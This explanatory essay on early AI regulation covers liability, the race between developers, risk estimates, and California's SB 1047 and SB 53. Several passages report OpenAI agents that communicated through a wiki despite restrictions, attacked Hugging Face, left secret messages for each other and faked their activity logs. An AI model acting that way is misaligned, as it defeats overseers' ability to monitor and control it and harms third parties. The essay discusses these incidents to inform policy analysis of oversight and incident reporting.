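The members of Congress who responded to Coxon wanted to act on AI before any catastrophe had happened. Governments more often wait until after a disaster. For example, they required ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board only after the *Titanic* sank. Advocates of earlier rules argue that waiting is a bad policy for AI because the companies would bear little of the loss, some losses are permanent, competition discourages caution, and outsiders know too little about the models.

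### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company can gain $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, so the release is a bad idea unless the public gets large benefits that the company can't charge for. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It expects to gain $4.5 billion overall and releases the model, even if the law makes it liable for all of the harm.

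Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality, and lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a judgment-proof firm takes up activities that are too dangerous, as when a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and that it spends too little on safety. In the AI example, suppose further tests would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. They would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion but the company's by only $0.25 billion, so the company would skip them. The example leaves out executives' concern for their reputations and their own survival.

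Liability is the most direct way to address an externality. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change. A tax suits carbon emissions because the damage per ton is fairly well known, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody knows how much risk a given decision adds, but people can often trace harm to the system that caused it, so liability suits it better.

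A company still can't pay more in ordinary damages than it has. Writing in Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. In a second example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

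The extra award is 200 times the actual harm, and American courts resist multiples that large. They also usually require malice or recklessness for such an award. The jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, though Weil fairly replies that a regulator must make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence.

The sum may also be too small. If only one in ten such systems fails in a way that leads to a lawsuit before it causes a catastrophe, a developer will expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion. The court would have to multiply the award by ten to restore the deterrent. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if there are no near misses.

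He also wants to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and this was still part of his proposal when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him in February. Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium covering losses they would never have paid. Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and otherwise it may make them less careful.

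*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making developers liable for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, whether or not they were careless, but only up to a limit. American law has treated nuclear power similarly since 1957. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The public would bear any loss above the limit, which would bring back the original problem.

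*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other gaps in liability law. Companies can move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that run AI projects can often claim immunity. Nobody can sue a company for the haste that follows when it publishes research that helps its rivals catch up. Liability also gives companies too little reason to do safety research that their competitors can use for free.

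The choice between liability and regulation is much older than AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared them on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and administrative costs. AI developers know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. The case for early rules is therefore compatible with liability, but it undermines the idea that lawsuits are enough.

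### Losses that nobody can repair

Compensation also works only if money can repair the harm, and money can't bring back the dead. Some smaller steps are irreversible too. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall the copies.

Waiting is more valuable when a decision may be irreversible. A government that delays a model for a year can still allow it later, after learning more, but once it allows the model, it may be unable to go back. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that delaying a transformative technology can be the best policy when its harms are irreversible. But waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and it also does irreversible harm to people who die before a delayed cure arrives.

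Licensing fits this problem best, because an authority can stop a model before it does harm. But the authority must be able to recognise a dangerous model. If Weil is right that no rules short of a ban would guarantee safety, the authority will sometimes approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones.

### The race between developers

A developer that wants to be careful may still hurry because it expects its rivals to hurry. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, with A's payoff first.

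| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 8 by holding back and 6 by racing, so it holds back. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it races. The same goes for B. They could both end up with 3 because neither trusts the other, which is why game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Now suppose that each gets 10 instead of 6 by racing when the other holds back. Racing is then better whatever the other does, so trust no longer helps, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

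Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Katzke, Futerman and Young, who consider the race between countries a trust dilemma because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. Which game applies depends on how large the players think the danger is. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 points each per round and two safe ones earn 1, so without any danger both are better off being unsafe. Two safe developers earn more over the whole game only if unsafe play carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything, and even then the unsafe move is more tempting in every round.

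A binding rule can solve either game. If the law penalizes each developer 4 points for racing, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does, even when racing would have earned 10 points. A chief executive can therefore race and ask for a law against racing without being a hypocrite. Pacing is the instrument that best fits this problem, because each company needs assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

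A national law can't fine a developer in another country. If only A is subject to the law, A holds back and B can choose whether to race. In the trust dilemma, B gets 8 for holding back and 6 for racing, so it holds back too, as long as it can see that A is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 8 for holding back and 10 for racing, so it races and A gets nothing. People who disagree about whether American rules would help China win may therefore be assuming different payoffs. A treaty could bind both developers if each could verify that the other complied.

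Real races have more than two players. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes universities, open-source communities and states as well as companies, although only a few of these can build the most capable models. Companies might also restrain themselves without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model of two profit-maximising firms to study when they would slow down without any government. In the model, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their own profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the public's losses, so this externality makes the race worse.

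### What the developers know

Developers see test results, training records and accidents before anyone else, and investors, customers and legislators can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of. In September 2026, details emerged of OpenAI agents that had used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository.

Disclosure is the most direct remedy, and independent testing can check whether a company's disclosures are true, but neither makes the company act on the results. A developer also can't disclose what it has missed. OpenAI, for example, missed that its models were working together before the Hugging Face hack.

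Regulators lack the same information, and Weil uses this to argue against detailed rules. He thinks an agency can spread safety practices that already work, but has few ways to make companies look for better ones. A company that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to use everything it knows. This is a good argument against a government writing engineering instructions, but a weaker one against disclosure, which would also give courts and insurers some of the information they need.

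### Are the probabilities good enough to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI extinction to be guesses because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory to base them on.

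Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Few participants changed their minds over months of debate.

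Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. They also think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

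Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of existential risk have no record of past cases behind them, but neither does the forecast in the same essay that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. A government also doesn't always need an exact probability. In the example with the $5 billion model, the release is a bad bet if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%. An official only has to judge whether the risk is above that threshold, although even that can be hard when forecasts are this far apart.

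People who agree that the probability estimates are poor can still disagree about how to weigh policies. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the policy with the best total. This lets policymakers compare risks, but a large enough imagined loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The problem is worst when the total includes everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments can't use an argument that counts all those people, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

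Precautionary reasoning puts less weight on the probability of a catastrophe. Its mild form is that a lack of proof doesn't excuse failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. Its strong form is that a developer must prove a system is safe before using it. The strong form has trouble when caution is also dangerous. It would forbid a new AI system that might kill people, but it could also forbid delaying the system, because the delay might leave people without a medicine. The mild form avoids this problem but leaves open how much a government should give up for safety, so somebody still has to compare the losses from regulating with the losses from not regulating.

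### How much spending would the risk justify?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%.

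How much of the $100,000 is worth spending depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. It also assumes that half of that risk is beyond anyone's control, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The people in the model care only about their own lives. On these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

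| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

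Jones's conclusion therefore depends on the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. His other baseline assumptions justify no spending if the risk is below about 0.25%. If we spread the tournament forecasts evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median is about 0.05% per decade, which would justify spending nothing. The AI experts' median is about 0.4%, which would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP. But nobody has measured how well such spending works, and the field might not know how to use that much money.

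The model is about how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI is coming anyway. It doesn't show that governments should choose licensing over liability, or that either would remove half of the avoidable risk. Jones does say that AI companies' actions have huge externalities, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### The cost of delay

If advanced AI cures diseases or makes people much richer, delaying it means more deaths and lower incomes, so a delay has to reduce the risk of extinction enough to make up for them. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a million of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points, to save as many of the eight billion people now alive, on average, as it lost. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have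 to reduce the risk by about 0.4 points.

Economists reach very different conclusions about whether AI's benefits are worth the danger. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and still conclude that society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop AI, they conclude that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even at the low probability they attribute to LeCun. In earlier work, published in 2024, Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), that result holds only if AI greatly extends people's lives or people keep gaining a good deal from extra wealth.

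Much of this disagreement is about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner assume that this happens fast enough to put a ceiling on how much better off wealth can make anyone. Under that assumption, even explosive growth can't make up for more than a small chance of death. Longer life is a different kind of benefit, and the prospect of it makes people willing to accept more risk.

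Some economists add that faster progress could make people safer, because a richer society can afford more protection and gets through the dangerous period sooner. This argument depends on safety improving at least as fast as capabilities, since otherwise faster progress only brings the danger sooner.

The five instruments also differ in how much delay they cause. Publishing a safety report takes little time, whereas getting a licence may take months. Weil argues that liability slows a company only when the risk it creates is greater than its expected benefit. He concedes that AI also brings benefits its developers can't charge for, but would rather subsidise those directly than excuse companies from paying for the harm they cause.

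### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they would rely on spam filters and browser warnings. A terrorist who gets a pathogen design from AI still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers should screen orders. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

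They contrast resilience with "nonproliferation", which includes licensing, chip export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. They expect people to evade such restrictions because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* estimates that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent that is as hard to get around.

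They accept some restrictions, but the more "extraordinary" a restriction is, the stronger the justification they want. A restriction is more extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They point to the American government's old export controls on encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. For years, free tools have also been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

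A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can provide that time. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires money and cooperation between many agencies. If legislators choose resilience over restrictions, they may fail to build it and have no restrictions in place either.

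The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies organise their safety work, partly as a way to pace AI development. But they think the incidents support their belief that trouble will come gradually, because the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm.

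This belief matters for liability as well as resilience. Weil's punitive damages depend on near misses, and societies usually build their defences after smaller attacks. Both approaches fail if humanity can't recover from the first serious loss of control. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. That is a large exception, since AI already does a growing share of AI research. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because defenders need strong AI too.

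### Who would control AI?

Rules that let only a few approved companies build powerful AI would give those companies and their regulators great power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect such rules to make society more fragile. If most software relies on one model, a single flaw affects all of it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would find it harder to study the models. The two also worry that the government would use its new powers for other purposes, and cite its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

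Defenders of regulation can reply that power is already concentrated. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a race to superintelligence might leave one company or government with far more power than any licensing office. That is a good reason not to trust the companies to regulate themselves, but a government could also abuse licensing. Unless courts can review its decisions, it could use a power meant for safety to refuse a licence to a company it dislikes.

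The objection applies most strongly to licensing and prohibition, but it also applies to liability. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that can't find an affordable insurer may deploy its system only if it has enough capital to cover the risk itself, a requirement the largest companies would find easiest to meet.

Keeping a superintelligence under control might require central authority over AI, but protecting people from those who abuse AI may require many competing developers and wide access to their models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they can't remove this tension, but they support several policies that help in both cases, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

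## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and its disclosure law of 2025

California's legislators have tried two ways of making AI developers more careful. SB 1047, a bill they passed in 2024, would have allowed developers to be taken to court over dangerous models. After the governor vetoed it, they passed SB 53 in 2025, a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report some incidents. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so the state's laws can affect models that people use everywhere.

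### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered some modified versions of existing models, for which the National Law Review gives thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. From 2027, a new Board of Frontier Models could have changed the compute thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

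Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered equally harmful crimes that an AI system committed on its own, and any other harm of comparable gravity.

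According to Inside Global Tech, developers would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. *SB 1047* would have prohibited them from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes other than training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, companies renting out large computer clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off their access.

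The bill came close to licensing, but no authority would have had to approve a model. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued them if they judged it badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers could have been liable for imminent threats to public safety as well as for actual harm. Liability for threats would have helped with Shavell's judgment-proof firms, because a court could have acted before the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

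### How both sides used the warnings

The Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, and Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. The opponents included LeCun, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI, whose chief executive, Altman, had signed the extinction statement the year before. Altman may have wanted different rules, but his company's opposition is some evidence against the view that he signed to bring about rules like these.

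The bill's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters thought the right time to act was before such models were known to exist. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Ng wanted legislators to deal with narrower problems such as deepfake pornography instead.

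The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he argued that the bill might give people "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a model was used, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any rules should follow from evidence about how AI was developing.

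One of these objections implies that the bill was too narrow, because small models can also be dangerous, and another implies that it was too broad, because it burdened harmless uses. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, so he was evidently willing to accept a crude threshold when it came with lighter duties. The objection about where a model is used is also weak when the risk is loss of control, because a model can cause harm before it is released, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did.

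After that hack, Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that AI systems escaping their developer's control were not science fiction. But the hack killed nobody and fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, so it doesn't settle whether a catastrophe is likely. Wiener also believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored both bills, thinks California could have started on mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent such incidents. This is plausible, although an auditor checking that a company follows its safety plan may still miss an unknown flaw in a test environment. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thought regulation should come from the federal government.

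### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended that the state "trust but verify". In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting SB 53 to follow that recommendation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

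The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
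- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government. Limiting it to a "single incident" excludes much more. Sixty suicides over a year would not count, even with clear evidence that a chatbot contributed to them, nor would a slow loss of human influence over institutions. The definition also makes no distinction between 51 deaths and human extinction.

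SB 53 has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun to do so. It must publish some basic facts about each new model when it releases it, such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It has three further duties:

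- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved.
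- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. Coxon trained language models at Anthropic, so he might not have qualified. His warning was also a general one, not a report of a specific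 danger.

Only the attorney general can enforce the publication and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company in the upper tier, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments removed an earlier maximum of $10 million, limited most reportable incidents to those that had already caused harm, and exempted false statements made in good faith. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

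The table shows what Wiener gave up between the two texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Required before training and published, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers publish their own and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No rule against release |
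| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | Developer describes how it uses outsiders |
| Lawsuits by the state | For harm and imminent threats as well as violations | For failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework |

An earlier draft of SB 53 did include audits, starting only in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Wiener also gained requirements in SB 53 that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

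### The case for disclosure

Legislators who regulate AI early may write bad rules that are hard to change, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Disclosure is meant to ease it. Companies choose the safety methods because they know the most about their models, but they have to show their methods and findings to the government and the public. Legislators can then use this better evidence to decide whether to write stricter rules.

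Disclosure also adds little burden, since the main developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made the promises in those frameworks binding. Before 2026 a company could quietly abandon its framework when a rival released a better model, but now the attorney general can sue it for doing so.

The law's main weakness is that each company writes the promises it has to keep. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports a February 2026 dispute over an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. OpenAI replied in part that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Calvin complained that the company would rather say this than admit it had neither followed the framework nor changed it before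 the release. Even if OpenAI was right, the public can learn little from an ambiguous framework about what a company will do.

A company may also break a clear promise without anyone outside noticing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Independent audits would help reveal such breaches, so dropping them from the 2025 law matters more than reducing the fines.

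The public sees only part of what developers disclose. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, and incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, so there is no official public count of incidents for the law's first year. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

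### The hack that OpenAI may not have had to report

The Hugging Face hack in the summer of 2026 was the law's first big test. The attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law arguably didn't apply. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

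OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would attack a real company, so the hack probably fell outside the exception for tests. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, but the non-profits METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. Although about 700 agents joined the attack, it injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the last condition is still difficult to meet.

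Arnold and Llerena point out that the 2025 law gets the order wrong, because an official often needs the details in a report to tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe. They would require companies to report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including in unreleased models. To keep the cost down, companies could report less serious events at regular intervals. The agency receiving the reports would need the power to ask questions, because the current law requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

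OpenAI told the public about the hack anyway, and later said that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until security improved. Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires, but they decide how much more. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to examining 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and both reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a May hijacking of a German website that the company had not disclosed.

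New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, had a similar history. The version that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in Illinois, which also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports. All three define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note, so New York's shorter deadline would not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. A federal law could also pre-empt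 all three.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. This definition fits the Hugging Face hack well but would leave out an agent that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring.

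*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, published on 18 November, for safety standards written by the state, mandatory independent testing, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom had already signed two bills to establish a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. His administration now recommends much of what he vetoed in 2024, though the new recommendations still need legislation.

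### Working out the 10^26 threshold

Both California bills use a compute threshold. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate before training whether the law will apply. For today's language models, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only these "active" ones count in the formula. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs

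6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4% below the threshold.

However, SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The developer in this example has 4 × 10^24 operations left before the model crosses the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so each token takes this model about 3.2 × 10^12 operations. The model would cross the threshold after about 1.25 trillion tokens. If a court decided that only the learning counts as training, the model would cross the threshold after about 1.7 trillion.

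The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate a model's training data. A company could train a very large model, have it write millions of worked solutions, and use these to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for how long a model can work on a problem once it is in use, though more time can make it more capable.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching the ability of a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

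Under SB 53, those are not frontier models. Anthropic doesn't have to publish transparency reports for them, and the law only encourages it to report incidents that involve them. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. According to the original post, Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so the additional compute that SB 53 counts doesn't push the other models over the threshold.

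Newsom's 2024 objection that a compute threshold would miss dangerous models therefore looks stronger now, although he had small, specialised models in mind and the threshold missed general-purpose models from a leading company. Anthropic's statement also showed that the threshold is hard for outsiders to check, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Before the statement, nobody outside Anthropic could say with confidence which Claude models the law covered. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, says that outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

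Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 since June, as IT之家 also reports. The European Union already uses that figure. A model with 400 billion active parameters would reach it after training on only about 4 trillion tokens. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently. According to the report, he also blames the law's higher threshold for its failure to cover the Hugging Face hack. State officials instead blamed the narrow definition of an incident, which a lower threshold would not change.

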